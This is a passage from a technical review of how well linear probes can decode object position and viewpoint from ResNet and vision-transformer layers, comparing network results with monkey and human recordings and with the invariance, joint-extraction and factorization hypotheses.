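where z̄ is the pooled vector. The steps use only the fact that a sum of products with the same W equals W times the sum, so the identity holds as long as no nonlinear step comes between the convolution and the averaging. The probe thus has only the 512 pooled numbers of ResNet-18 to work with, and in the ideal case it would be at chance. Islam and colleagues found that it could decode the cell, whereas a shuffled version failed. They obtained the same result with a ResNet-18 trained to label every pixel of a picture.

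Applying ResNet-50's class readout to each location before pooling gives a map of class scores whose average is the usual score. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) did this for a range of classifiers, including versions of ResNet-50, and found that the maps roughly locate the object, sometimes even when averaging has diluted the evidence so much that the network predicts the wrong class. An object's position can therefore be read from the last grid without training a probe on position. But this method relies on the order of the grid, which is not available to the probe on z̄.

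Kayhan and van Gemert compared random weights with trained ones. They shrank ImageNet photographs to 56 pixels, put each at the top left or bottom right of a black square, and added a black border of up to 512 pixels around the square. They tested three versions of ResNet-18: one with random frozen convolutions, one with frozen convolutions from ImageNet training, and one trained from scratch on the position task. Because ResNet-18 ends with global average pooling and a linear layer, the two frozen versions are again linear probes on pooled activations. The random network distinguished the two positions only when they were fairly close to the edge of the image. The ImageNet network worked farther from the edge, and the network trained on the task worked farthest from it. ResNet-18 still succeeded with a border of 128 pixels, which is more than the 112 pixels between the centre of an ordinary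 ImageNet input and its edge.

Some of the position information in pooled activations therefore comes from the architecture, and ImageNet training extends it farther from the border. This test doesn't show whether training on categories makes position easier or harder to decode overall, because it involves only two places and varies only their distance from the border.

Both experiments on frozen networks used black backgrounds, and background colour can affect the results. *Position, Padding and Predictions* tested networks without padding that had to name small photographs pasted anywhere on a 13 by 13 grid. The networks reached 78.8% on a black canvas and 24.9% on a white one, because a black surround acts much like zero padding. A position probe on pooled activations could therefore do worse on the photographic backgrounds of the invented set than those two experiments suggest.

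### Invariance and decodability

The finding that ImageNet training extends the reach of position decoding seems to clash with other results of Biscione and Bowers. In their test with a single training location, networks pretrained on ImageNet always recognized objects in new places better than networks that started from random weights. They also measured how similar a network's activations in the penultimate layer are when the same object appears in two places. If T is the average cosine similarity between two placements of one object and U the average between different objects, their index is

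I = (T − U) / (1 − U).

The invariance score is 1 when moving an object doesn't change the network's representation of it, and 0 when the representations of an object at different positions are no more alike than those of different objects. Untrained networks almost always scored below 0.2. After training on one set of objects that appeared all over the image, networks averaged 0.83 on other sets.

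A probe can decode position even when the index is high, just as category can be decoded well before it dominates the similarities between pictures. If moving an object from left to right changes one of 100 equal activations to 0, the cosine similarity is still 0.995, yet a probe on that activation gets the side right every time. A category readout that gives that activation little weight works equally well on both sides. Biscione and Bowers measured how little the activations change overall, while Kayhan and van Gemert measured whether the remaining change is consistent enough to decode position. Training can reduce the overall change while making position easier to decode from what remains.

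The remaining variation affects classification somewhat. Kayhan and van Gemert trained a ResNet-50 on 200 ImageNet classes and found that its answers for the same picture at two random diagonal shifts of up to 64 pixels agreed 90.2% of the time. Agreement rose to 92.8% with padding that treats all locations equally and blurring before each downsampling step.

### Vision transformers

Grid location appears to change differently across the layers of vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and usually receive an explicit signal for each patch's location. Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, trained linear probes to predict each patch's grid location from every layer of two models that answer questions about pictures. Location was decodable in the early layers of the image encoders and had largely vanished by the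 last ones. The language model that receives the encoder's output then rebuilt it, using traces that remained at the corners. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (2026) reports that probe accuracy in a transformer trained on category labels fell from 100% at the first three blocks to 44.7% at the seventh and 8.1% at the twelfth. Chance was 0.5%, since there were 196 possible locations.

A transformer that gets its position signal at the input can gradually lose it. There is less reason to expect this decline in a ResNet, because every padded convolution marks the border again. However, no comparable curve across the blocks of a ResNet is available to test this.

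Even in transformers, information about object positions can remain when information about grid location fades. *SpaRRTa* (2026) found that probes read spatial relations between objects best from the 18th and 20th of 24 layers in two large transformers. In rendered scenes, the linear probes in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* could even predict object positions from the average of the patch vectors in DINOv3, a transformer trained without labels, with a mean R² of 0.82.

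## Viewpoint

When an object moves across the frame, the output of a convolution shifts with it, but no similar rule holds when the object turns in depth. The architecture alone therefore gives little reason to expect that a layer does or doesn't encode a car's orientation, so this has to be measured. A viewpoint label also depends on more choices than a position label does.

### Reference poses and angles

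An object's orientation is the rotation that takes it from a reference pose to its pose in the picture. *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations* (Cooper, Harari and colleagues, 2021) describes this rotation by three Euler angles, which are turns about the axes of a reference coordinate system. Collections of photographs usually describe it in terms of the camera, as azimuth (the direction around the object), elevation (the height above or below it) and camera tilt. The invented image set varies only azimuth.

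Someone has to choose the reference pose for each object. This is often easy within a category. *Render for CNN* (2015) took its computer models from ShapeNet, whose models come aligned, so all cars can share one definition of 0 degrees. There may be no good choice across categories. Mahendran, Ali and Vidal (2017), in *Convolutional Networks for Object Category and 3D Pose Estimation from 2D Images*, considered using an object's principal directions, such as its longest axis, but noted that these are not defined consistently across categories. A car's longest axis runs from front to back, while a sofa's runs from side to side.

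The rotation of the object relative to the camera alone determines which surfaces are visible. On a plain background, turning a car 90 degrees clockwise gives the same view as moving the camera 90 degrees anticlockwise around it. In a furnished room, the moving camera also faces a different wall, from which a probe could decode the camera's direction. A lamp that stays put while the camera moves causes a similar problem, because the bright side of the car shifts across the picture. The invented set avoids both cues by turning the objects under fixed lighting and pasting them onto random photographs.

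A regression on the raw number of degrees fails because azimuth is circular. If a probe can't tell a picture of a car at 359 degrees from one at 1 degree, its best single answer is the mean, 180 degrees, which is the back of the car. Predicting the sine and cosine avoids this, because the squared distance between the points (cos a, sin a) and (cos b, sin b) on the unit circle is

(cos a − cos b)² + (sin a − sin b)² = 2 − 2 cos(a − b),

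which depends only on the difference between the angles. The distance is 0.035 for 359 and 1 degrees, and 2 for opposite directions. *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations* (2026) fits one ridge regression to the sine and another to the cosine. The signs and ratio of the two outputs then give the angle. If the penalty on large weights shrinks both outputs by half, R² falls but the decoded angle stays the same.

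If a rectangular table looks the same after half a turn, its views at angles θ and θ + 180° are identical, but the corresponding points (cos θ, sin θ) lie on opposite sides of the unit circle. A probe that minimizes squared error predicts their midpoint, the centre of the circle, which gives no direction. Predicting cos 2θ and sin 2θ works better because both values are the same for the two views, but it recovers the angle only up to half a turn.

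Mirror symmetry causes a milder problem. Farzmahdi, Zarco and colleagues (2023) found in *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks* that units in the fully connected layers of object-trained networks respond similarly to mirrored views, such as the left and right profiles of a car. If viewpoint is measured as an angle from the front, mirrored views have the same cosine and opposite sines. A probe on a layer that responded identically to both views could therefore still distinguish front from back, but not left from right.

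For a single angle, random guessing is wrong by 90 degrees on average. For a full rotation, Mahendran and colleagues measure the error as the angle of the one turn that would take the predicted rotation R to the true rotation R*:

error = arccos[(trace(RᵀR*) − 1) / 2].

A rotation guessed at random is off by about 126 degrees on average. A probe that always predicts a typical view has a much lower average error, because few photographs show a bus from below or upside down.

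### Familiar objects and left-out objects

If a probe decodes the azimuth of the twelve invented objects almost perfectly on new pictures, the layer might encode azimuth the same way for all objects or encode each object's views separately.

In an extreme case of separate encoding, a layer would have 96 activations, one for each pairing of an object with a view. Each activation would be 1 when the picture shows its pairing and 0 otherwise. A probe could then predict the cosine correctly at every position and on every background by giving each activation a weight equal to the cosine of its view. But if probe training left out the third car, that car's eight activations would be 0 in every training picture, so ridge regression would give them a weight of 0. When tested on the third car, the probe would predict 0 for both sine and cosine, which doesn't correspond to any direction.

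If the layer instead has two activations equal to cos θ and sin θ for every object, the probe works equally well on the third car, as long as that car's angle is measured from the same reference pose. Measuring it from the car's side instead of its front would make every prediction wrong by 90 degrees, which is the average error of random guessing.

| What the layer encodes | Familiar object, new picture | Object left out of probe training |
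|---|---|---|
| Each object–view pair separately | correct | no direction |
| Sine and cosine, shared by all objects | correct | correct |
| The same, with the left-out object's angle measured from its side | correct | off by 90 degrees |

A probe can score high on familiar objects even if the layer encodes viewpoint differently for each object, but it can score high on a left-out object only if objects share a code. A low score on a left-out object could mean that the layer lacks a shared code, but it could also result from mismatched reference poses or too few training objects. Leaving out one car while keeping two others is an easier test than leaving out all cars, because the probe can use whatever the cars have in common.

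### Known objects and known categories, layer by layer

*Digging Deep into the layers of CNNs* (Bakry et al., 2015) was an early study of viewpoint across layers and took a geometric approach. As an object makes a full turn, a layer's activations trace a closed curve, called the object's view manifold. A network could make categories easy to separate either by shrinking each curve to a point, which would destroy viewpoint information, or by moving the curves apart while keeping their shape, which would preserve it.

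Bakry and colleagues tested this on RGB-D, a collection of household objects filmed on a turntable, using a pretrained network without shortcuts. Category became easier to separate linearly almost all the way up to FC6, the first of three fully connected layers near the output. Pose estimation got worse with depth, but its accuracy was still around 63% in the upper layers, although the network had never trained on pose labels. They estimated that roughly 90% of the manifolds at FC6 were linearly separable and 65% preserved pose, so the manifolds had evidently moved apart without shrinking to points.

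Mahendran and colleagues froze a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and compared the features at the end of layer2, layer3 and layer4, which they call stages 3, 4 and 5. For each stage, they trained a separate readout for each object category to predict the full rotation. The photographs came from PASCAL3D+, which covers twelve kinds of rigid object with labelled viewpoints. The test photographs came from a different source than the training photographs and mostly show new individuals of familiar categories, so this test falls between the two kinds described above. The table gives the median error in degrees for some of the categories.

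| Category | layer3 | layer4 |
|---|---|---|
| Bus | 5.0 | 7.6 |
| Bottle | 9.6 | 9.2 |
| Car | 10.4 | 13.3 |
| Aeroplane | 18.4 | 27.1 |
| Chair | 26.8 | 47.8 |
| Boat | 40.9 | 62.4 |
| Mean of all twelve categories | 19.9 | 29.7 |

The error was larger at layer4 than at layer3 in eleven of the twelve categories, all except bottle, and it was also larger at layer2 than at layer3. The low error for bottles can't come from decoding azimuth, since an upright bottle looks much the same from all sides. It must come from elevation, camera tilt and whatever convention the annotators used for azimuth.

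Layer4 gave the readouts twice as many inputs as layer3, so a shortage of inputs can't explain its larger errors. The readouts were small networks with two hidden layers rather than linear probes, and they still recovered less about viewpoint from layer4. However, each readout had exactly one input per channel, so the inputs left out the spatial grid. A car's viewpoint may lie partly in the arrangement of its parts, such as headlights to the left of a door, and a readout of the whole layer4 grid might recover it. The comparison therefore ranks per-channel summaries of the layers rather than all the information the layers encode.

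Giving each category its own readout also helped. When a single readout network predicted rotation for all twelve categories from layer3, with 5,000 units in its first hidden layer, the mean error rose from 19.9 to 24.3 degrees. The error rose from 26.8 to 44.1 degrees for chairs but stayed at 14.6 for sofas. Categories thus seem to share some but not all of their viewpoint code, although inconsistent reference poses could produce the same pattern.

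### Face shape and face texture

Global average pooling doesn't remove viewpoint completely. In *Deeper Interpretability of Deep Networks*, Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2018) trained a ten-layer ResNet to identify 2,000 computer-generated faces in images that varied in head direction, lighting, age and expression. It identified more than 99.9% of new images correctly. They then made 20,000 versions of each of two faces at each of five head directions, from −30 to +30 degrees, 10,000 with random changes to three-dimensional shape and 10,000 with random changes to surface texture.

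Xu, Zhan and colleagues computed the dissimilarity between the final average pooling activations for every pair of images of one face. When shape varied and texture stayed fixed, images with the same head direction had more similar activations than images with different directions. This pattern was absent when texture varied and shape stayed fixed. They conclude that the pooled activations represent face shape in a viewpoint-dependent way and face texture in a viewpoint-invariant way.

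The network's heavy reliance on texture could also explain the texture result. The shape changes left its accuracy at 100%, while the texture changes lowered it by about 55%. Random texture changes therefore probably altered the activations a lot, which could have hidden a difference between head directions as large as the one in the shape images. As with category, a linear probe might still decode head direction even if it hardly affects the dissimilarities.

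It also tests each face separately, so it can't show whether different faces share a code for head direction. Dhar and colleagues measured head direction across thousands of people in a deeper face ResNet and found it least accessible in the final layer, which fits the decline between layer3 and layer4 in Mahendran and colleagues' results.

### Objects absent from probe training

In *Assessing equivariance in visual neural representations*, Jagadeesh, Xiao and Livingstone (2024) ran both tests on the same images and networks. They rendered 20 objects from 50 camera positions spread evenly over a sphere, with neighbouring cameras roughly 30 degrees apart. They used ridge regression to predict the camera's three coordinates on the sphere, which represent two angles in the same way that sine and cosine represent one. The networks, all trained on ImageNet, included ResNet-18 and ResNet-50.

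| Network | Activations tested |
|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | inside the first block of layer2; output of the first block of layer3; output of layer4; class scores |
| ResNet-50 | output of the second block of layer2; output of layer3; output of layer4; class scores |

Most of the networks' features predicted viewpoint well above chance when the images were divided at random between training and test sets. No network's features did so when one object was left out and the other 19 were used for training. The individual scores are plotted as bars without numbers, so the difference between the two tests is clear but the ranking of layers is not.

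Even the random split requires a little more than memorizing pairs, because each pairing of object and camera position occurs in only one image. The probe has to interpolate to a held-out image from nearby views of the same object. The 96-activation code above would fail this test, but a smooth code, in which neighbouring views of an object activate overlapping sets of units, would pass it and still fail on a new object.

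The failure on new objects is weaker evidence against a shared code than it looks. Jagadeesh and colleagues chose their objects from a large public collection and do not describe aligning them to face the same way. If the objects were not aligned, decoding would fail even if the network had a perfect shared code for "seen from the front". Nineteen objects are also few for learning which of thousands of activations depend on viewpoint and which depend on the appearance of particular objects.

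They showed the same images to one monkey and recorded from neurons in IT. Category and individual identity could be decoded from the responses. To look for a viewpoint code, they asked whether the responses contain a copy of the sphere of camera positions. Let nᵢ be the responses of the 29 neurons to view i of an object, and Rᵢⱼ the rotation that takes camera position i to position j. They searched for a projection P from 29 dimensions to 3 such that

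P nⱼ ≈ Rᵢⱼ P nᵢ for every pair of views.

A projection of the responses from 29 dimensions to three is equivariant to rotation if turning the object rotates the projected response in the same way. With 3 × 29 = 87 adjustable weights, a projection can partly fit 50 views even in scrambled order, so the search for a projection was repeated with the views shuffled. The true order gave a smaller error, so inferior temporal (IT) cortex has some equivariance. But a late layer of AlexNet, reduced to 29 dimensions, had about as much, and earlier AlexNet layers and the raw pixels had more.

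Jagadeesh and colleagues conclude that IT is unlikely to be the basis of equivariant object perception. But the sample of 29 neurons is small, and Hong and colleagues found in other recordings that IT does encode pose. The high score for pixels also shows that equivariance for a single object is a modest achievement. An object's picture changes only slightly when the object turns slightly, and a projection fitted to that object alone can exploit this.

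### A shared code in simple scenes

Probes can decode viewpoint from newer networks on new scenes if the scenes are simple enough. In *Beyond the Training Cameras*, Ding (2026) rendered pairs of spheres, one red and one blue, and moved the camera while keeping both centres at fixed pixels, so that object position carried no information about viewpoint. The probes decoded the camera's direction relative to the line joining the spheres, so neither sphere needed a defined front. Ding tested eight frozen models, none of them a ResNet, on scenes not used to train the probes.

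In every model, the scenes shared a plane in activation space in which the difference between the activations at the two spheres followed (cos α, sin α), where α is the viewing angle. This plane explained between 41% and 87% of the variance that remained after subtracting each scene's average. The result is informative because the plane is shared across scenes. Finding such a plane for one object would mean little, as Ding points out, because almost any response that varies smoothly around a circle has a sine and cosine component.

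To check whether simple measurements could explain the accuracy, Ding also gave a small nonlinear decoder only the sizes, positions and shadows of the spheres. The table gives mean errors in degrees for new camera paths, first close to the camera positions used to train the probe and then far from them.

| Decoder | Close to training cameras | Far from training cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on DINOv2 (trained without labels) | 2.6 | 6.8 |
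| Linear probe on CLIP (trained on captioned images) | 2.6 | 8.0 |
| Linear probe on Stable Diffusion 3 (an image generator) | 6.5 | 22.3 |
| Nonlinear decoder of sizes, positions and shadows | 2.4 | 63.4 |

A handful of image measurements can decode viewpoint as well as a large network when the test viewpoints are close to those used in training. High scores on familiar views, including those in the ResNet studies, could therefore come from cues as simple as the width of the object's outline.

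When scanned household objects replaced the spheres, no model had a plane shared across pairs of objects. Each pair had its own, and a probe fitted to one pair could recover the angle to within a few degrees near its training cameras. This resembles the pattern in Jagadeesh and colleagues' results, but Ding had rotated every scanned object at random, so the objects' fronts gave no consistent information about the angle. The lack of a shared plane therefore doesn't rule out a code shared by aligned cars or chairs.

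### Unseen pairings of category and viewpoint

A test of intermediate difficulty holds out combinations of object and view, though each object and each view appears in training. For example, the training images might show a Ford Thunderbird only from the front and a Mitsubishi Lancer only from the side, and the network must then identify both the car and the view when the Thunderbird appears from the side. Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) ran this kind of test on ResNet-18 and other convolutional networks in *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*. They trained the networks from scratch on both category and viewpoint, so their results show what a ResNet can learn rather than what a network trained on ImageNet encodes.

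One of their datasets shows five car models from five ranges of azimuth, which makes 25 pairings. They held out five pairings, with each car and each range held out once, and varied how many of the other 20 they trained on while keeping the total number of images fixed. Networks trained on more pairings did somewhat worse on new images of those pairings but much better on the held-out ones.

They also compared a single ResNet-18 that feeds both readouts with two ResNet-18s that share no layers. The shared network did as well or slightly better on trained pairings. The separate networks did much better on held-out pairings, and doubling the width of the shared network didn't close the gap. A shared representation can therefore look adequate if it is tested only on trained pairings.

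Madan and colleagues link this to individual units. For a unit that prefers some category, let A be its average activation for that category and B its average for the others, with all activations scaled to between 0 and 1. Its selectivity S and its invariance to viewpoint I are

S = (A − B) / (A + B),  I = 1 − (highest − lowest activation for the preferred category across views),

and its specialization is √(S × I). A unit at 0.9 for the Thunderbird from every side and 0.1 for all other cars has S = 0.8, I = 1 and a specialization of 0.89. A unit at 1 for the Thunderbird from the front and 0 for everything else has perfect selectivity but an invariance of 0, so its specialization is 0. It is the object–view pair from the 96-activation example. For units that prefer a viewpoint, the score swaps the roles of category and viewpoint.

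After the last convolutional stage, about half the units in the shared network preferred a category and half a viewpoint. Specialization increased across layers and with the number of training pairings, and was higher in the separate networks. These trends match the accuracy on held-out pairings, but Madan and colleagues did not alter specialization directly to test whether it causes the improvement.

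Training a network on some objects from all orientations helps it recognize other objects only after certain rotations. Cooper and colleagues trained ResNet-18 to identify 50 objects, showing some from all orientations and the rest only from a narrow range. The more objects they showed from all orientations, the better the network recognized the rest in new orientations, but only in those that amount to rotating a familiar view within the picture plane. Such a rotation, like turning a picture of an aeroplane upside down, rearranges surfaces already shown in the training images of that aeroplane. Rotating the aeroplane in depth reveals new surfaces, which training on other aeroplanes did little to help the network predict.

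### Oriented edges in late layers

Reports that late layers encode "orientation" can refer to something simpler than viewpoint, such as the tilt of a pattern. Karami, Nigam and colleagues (2026), in *Re-emergence of orientation coding in primate IT cortex and deep networks*, showed two monkeys striped patterns tilted at 45 or 135 degrees and decoded the tilt from brain scans. Accuracy was about 66% in V1, 57% to 68% in the areas between V1 and IT, and 57% to 64% in the two parts of IT. Chance was 50%, so the information never disappeared. The many small clusters of tilt-sensitive tissue gave way to fewer, larger ones in V3 and V4, then reappeared in IT.

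Karami and colleagues also examined 17 ImageNet networks, including ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, but only at the penultimate layer, so they couldn't observe a fall and return across depth. Activation differed more between the two tilts in units that responded to faces, bodies and objects (0.18 on average) than in units that responded to only one of these categories (0.14). This measure is a raw difference in activation, so units with stronger responses overall may score higher for that reason alone.

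In most of the networks, the units that responded to all three kinds were also more sensitive to earlier layers. ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 showed the opposite. Karami and colleagues suggest that residual corrections remove low-level features from later layers, but they did not test this, and the shortcut alone passes those features on. The tilt of a stripe is also a property of the flat image, whereas a car that turns 45 degrees in depth keeps its wheels on the ground and its door posts upright. Edge information that remains in later layers could help a probe recognize particular views of a familiar object, but it doesn't encode viewpoint itself.

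### The layers that carry viewpoint

For objects the probe was trained on, viewpoint is linearly decodable at most of the depths tested in ImageNet networks, and some viewpoint information remains after average pooling in a face ResNet. For new individuals of a known category, the end of layer3 gives the best decoding of the three places tested in ResNet-50, at least for nonlinear readouts of one number per channel. For objects left out of probe training, no tested layer of ResNet-18 or ResNet-50 has given a score above chance. A viewpoint code shared across objects would be most likely to appear among aligned objects of a single category, for example when a probe is trained on many cars and tested on one left out. The existing leave-one-out result doesn't settle that case.

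## Whether training on categories removes position and viewpoint

After ImageNet training, a probe on the pooled activations of a ResNet can still recover an object's position, and a readout of layer4 gives the orientation of a bus with a median error of about eight degrees. Training on category labels therefore doesn't erase position or viewpoint, but it could make them harder or easier to decode than they were from the network's random starting weights. There are three main accounts of what happens, and the evidence comes from monkeys, people and networks.

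### Three hypotheses

According to the invariance hypothesis, a network learns to ignore information that its task doesn't require. A car's category doesn't depend on where it is in the frame or which way it faces, so each layer should remove some of the variation due to position and viewpoint. Xie and colleagues predict from this hypothesis that if position varies in the training images but doesn't affect the correct answer, the trained network will respond less to position, and a probe will decode it less well.

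Hong and colleagues (2016) proposed instead that the ventral stream extracts all useful object properties together. Category, position, size and pose should then all become easier to decode at each successive area. If a network works the same way, training it on category alone should also make position easier to decode.

Lindsey and Issa (2024) proposed the factorization hypothesis in *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks*. It holds that a network can keep variation due to pose without harming recognition, as long as this variation lies along different directions in activation space from the differences between categories. If so, training should change the directions of the pose variation more than its amount.

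These hypotheses are partly about different quantities. Invariance is about how much the activations change when an object moves or turns, joint extraction is about how well a probe can read that change, and factorization is about the direction of the change. A layer can therefore be both nearly invariant to viewpoint and factorized. Viewpoint, like position, would be impossible to decode only if the layer were completely invariant to it.

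### The premises of the invariance argument

Class scores should not depend on an object's position or viewpoint, but the activations they are computed from still can. ResNet-50's last layer multiplies the pooled activations by a 1,000 × 2,048 weight matrix W, so if moving a car changes those activations by a vector v, the scores change by Wv. Since W has only 1,000 rows, there are at least 2,048 − 1,000 = 1,048 independent directions v for which Wv = 0. The pooled activations could vary with position along any of these directions without changing the class scores.

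The argument also assumes that training pushes the network to remove such variation. Cross-entropy depends on the pooled activations h only through the scores Wh, so its slope is zero along those 1,048 directions and it does not directly push the network to remove variation there. Other effects of training might do so. The neural collapse described earlier would remove position along with everything else that varies within a class, though it appears to be incomplete on new photographs.

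The invariance argument also assumes that a property the output doesn't need is of no use earlier in the network, which is doubtful for viewpoint. The front of a car shows headlights and a grille, and its side shows doors and two wheels. A network has to detect these parts before it can classify both views as a car, and detectors for headlights and doors respond differently to different views. An early layer could remove viewpoint only if the network had nearly finished recognizing the object by that layer. The argument is therefore more plausible for the last layers than for the middle ones.

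As the activation counts showed, the layers before pooling also have room for irrelevant properties, so networks have little need to discard them there to save space. Still, networks do discard some properties they could have kept. In Hermann and Lampinen's experiments, training ResNet-50 on one of shape, texture and colour made the others harder to decode than from a network with random weights. This is the best evidence for the invariance hypothesis in a ResNet, but the experiments didn't test position or viewpoint.

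### Objects in clutter and stripes on grey

Hong and colleagues tested joint extraction in monkeys. They rendered 64 three-dimensional objects in eight categories (animals, boats, cars, chairs, faces, fruits, planes and tables) and pasted them onto randomly chosen photographs to make 5,760 images. Position, size and pose varied a little in one subset of the images, moderately in another and widely in a third. They recorded the responses of neurons in V4 and IT to these images and fitted linear classifiers and regressions to predict each property from the responses.

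IT gave better predictions than V4 for category, and also for position, size and pose. The result for position was the most surprising, because neuroscientists had often treated position as a simple property that early areas encode best. IT's pattern of easy and difficult tasks also matched human performance better than V4's did.

*Linear Readout of Neural Manifolds with Continuous Variables* (2026) reanalysed the same recordings with a measure called regression capacity, which doesn't require fitting a decoder and testing it on held-out images. Size, horizontal position and vertical position were all easier to decode from V4 than from the pixels, and easier still from IT. This supports the original analysis, but the data come from the same monkeys, so it isn't independent evidence.

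Hong and colleagues then ran the corresponding test on a convolutional network of an earlier design than the ResNet. They trained it on ImageNet categories and, at successive points during training, fitted linear readouts for every property to its top hidden layer. Position decoding improved as training went on, although the network never received a position label. At the end of training, the top hidden layer gave the best scores on every task, including those unrelated to category. Because the measurements begin early in training, they also provide a rough comparison with random weights, which many probing studies lack.

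IT's advantage depended on the images. In a control experiment, Hong and colleagues used patches of stripes on a plain grey background and decoded the position of the patch and the tilt of the stripes. With these images, IT had no advantage over earlier stages of vision. Increasing depth therefore improves position decoding when the object's position is difficult to read from early responses, but not in general.

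A simple example shows why clutter makes position difficult to decode. Take a row of five locations with coordinates −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and a channel that is 1 wherever there is an edge. If the only edge belongs to an object at location 2, the sum of the activations weighted by their coordinates gives the correct position, 2. Now add a background that puts an edge at each of the other locations with probability one half. The weighted sum then averages 1, with a standard deviation of 1.2. Doubling the probe's weights corrects the average but also doubles the standard deviation to 2.4, which makes the estimate nearly useless in a row of five locations.

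A deeper channel that responds to cars but not to background edges would again give a weighted sum of 2. A network has to develop such channels to name objects against varied backgrounds, and until the grid disappears, they also indicate where the object is. Category training could plausibly improve position decoding in this way. This explanation applies less directly to viewpoint, because a channel that responds to a car equally from all sides marks its location but not its orientation.

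### Identity and other features in the human brain

Scans of the human brain seem to support invariance. Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam (2021), in *Limits to visual representational correspondence*, draw on two studies in which they compared brain responses to pictures of real objects with the activations of convolutional networks. They found that the coding of object identity strengthened along the human ventral pathway, while the coding of other features weakened.

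Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam also examined how well the relations among objects are preserved when the objects are transformed. Suppose the response to a small car is more like the response to a small bus than to a small chair. If the same is true when all three are large, the representation has preserved their relation across the change in size. This tolerance increased from lower to higher areas of the human brain but decreased from lower to higher layers in the 14 networks they tested. They suggest that the networks group the different views of an object by attaching the same label to each, without keeping the relations between objects constant.

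The network result counts against the invariance hypothesis, which predicts that relations among objects should become more stable with depth as activations depend less on size or position. But a loss of tolerance doesn't mean that probes do better or worse. A network might place all cars on one side of a threshold and all chairs on the other at every size, while rearranging the cars on their side as size changes.

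The human results are harder to reconcile with the monkey recordings. One difference is that a brain scan averages the activity of many neurons in each small volume of tissue, so it can miss information that electrodes would pick up. The measures also differ, and a feature can become weaker relative to identity but still be easy to decode. *IRIS* (2026) found a clear example of this in vision transformers, using ridge regression on the average patch activations to predict the tilt of striped patterns. Decodability was above 95% in every model and layer tested, including layers where tilt no longer determined which pictures had similar activations.

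### Position in a network trained on categories

Xie and colleagues tested the invariance prediction by changing how much a property varies during training. They used the 3D graphics engine ThreeDWorld to render 1.3 million images of their 548 object models. Each image shows one object at a random position and orientation in one of ten indoor and outdoor settings, with varied lighting. They scaled the objects so that the longest axis always has the same length, which prevents a network from using an object's typical size to identify it.

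They then trained ResNets from random weights on these images. In the main comparison, the networks differed only in their training target. A network trained on rotation has six outputs, a sine and a cosine for each of three angles. The table gives the number of outputs and a brain score for each ResNet-50. The score measures how well linear combinations of the network's activations predict recorded responses in V1, V2, V4 and IT, averaged over the four areas.

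| Training target | Outputs | Brain score |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from camera | 1 | 0.399 |
| Position in the frame | 2 | 0.405 |
| Rotation | 6 | 0.403 |
| Category | 117 | 0.412 |
| Identity | 548 | 0.412 |
| All of these together | 674 | 0.411 |
| ImageNet categories, on photographs | 1,000 | 0.430 |
| None (random weights) | – | 0.238 |

A network trained to estimate only the distance to the object predicts responses in the ventral stream almost as well as one trained on 117 categories. A good match with the brain is therefore poor evidence that the ventral stream developed for categorization alone. The two networks could score similarly because they learned similar representations, or because the measure of brain match is too crude to distinguish them.

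To find out, Xie and colleagues compared ResNet-18s trained on the different targets, using centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let X and Y be the activations of two networks for the same images, with one row per image and the average subtracted from each column. Then

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The result is 1 if the two networks give the same pattern of similarities among the images, up to an overall scale. Through the first three stages, networks with different targets were often no less alike than networks with the same target and different random starting weights. They diverged in layer4, and those trained on rotation diverged the most. Like other similarity measures, CKA mostly reflects the directions with the greatest variance, so it can't settle whether a probe could decode position equally well from both networks.

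The decoding experiment addresses this question. For each target, Xie and colleagues trained one group of ResNet-18s on the full set of images and another on a set in which a property unrelated to the target didn't vary. They held position constant by pointing the camera at the centre of the object in every image, and category constant by using objects from only one category. Each restricted set had 1.3 million images, the same number as the full set. If networks learn to ignore irrelevant variation, the unrelated property should be harder to decode from the networks trained on the full set.

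They froze the networks and fitted linear probes to activations for 2,000 held-out images in which every property varied. They first reduced any layer with more than 6,515 activations to 6,515 random weighted sums, because the early layers have tens of thousands of activations or more. With 2,000 images, this many sums should keep the squared distance between any two images within about 10% of its original value. The probes on the convolutional layers could therefore still use information from the spatial grid, although the sums scrambled it. Each comparison used six networks per group and five training and test splits of the images.

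Category was easier to decode from the intermediate layers of networks trained on distance, position or rotation if their training images included many categories. Similarly, position was easier to decode from the intermediate layers of networks trained on distance, rotation or category if objects appeared all over the frame during training. In the networks trained on category, however, position was harder to decode from the global average pooling layer and the class scores after training with objects in varied positions than after training with centred objects.

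The same training can make position easier to decode in the middle of a ResNet and harder to decode at the end. This fits the premises above, because the class readout acts directly on the pooled activations, where variation with position can change the predicted category. The reversal also agrees with Biscione and Bowers's finding that training on objects placed all over the image makes the penultimate layer more invariant to position.

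The improvement in the intermediate layers is weaker evidence for joint extraction than it may seem, because it comes from comparing two trained networks. One was trained only on centred objects, so its lower score could partly reflect the unfamiliar off-centre objects in the probe images. Xie and colleagues found that category decoding was usually much better from networks trained on spatial targets than from untrained ones, but they report no such comparison for position. The experiment therefore shows that varying position during category training improves position decoding in the intermediate layers, but not that category training improves it over random weights.

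It also does not test viewpoint in the same way. The researchers trained networks on rotation, but they never removed variation in rotation when it was irrelevant to the task. As Xie and colleagues point out, learning rotation also involves learning what the object is. However, a network can learn what an object is without computing its angle from a reference pose.

### Separate directions for category and pose

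A layer can keep a large amount of variation due to pose and still support good category decoding. Lindsey and Issa measure this with two quantities, computed separately for each property of the scene:

factorization = 1 − (variance due to the property within the subspace of the other properties) / (variance due to the property),

invariance = 1 − (variance due to the property) / (variance due to all properties).

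The subspace of the other properties is found by averaging the activations over all values of the property of interest and keeping the directions that account for 90% of the variance among these averages. The factorization of the property of interest is 0 if changing that property moves the activations only within this subspace, and 1 if it moves them only at right angles to the subspace.

Suppose a layer has two activations, and the images show cars and chairs from the front and from the side. The first activation is +2 for cars and −2 for chairs, and the second is 0 for both. Viewpoint then adds a shift of length s at an angle θ to the category axis, in one direction for front views and in the opposite direction for side views. The variance due to viewpoint is s², of which s² cos² θ lies along the category axis, so

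factorization = 1 − cos² θ = sin² θ.

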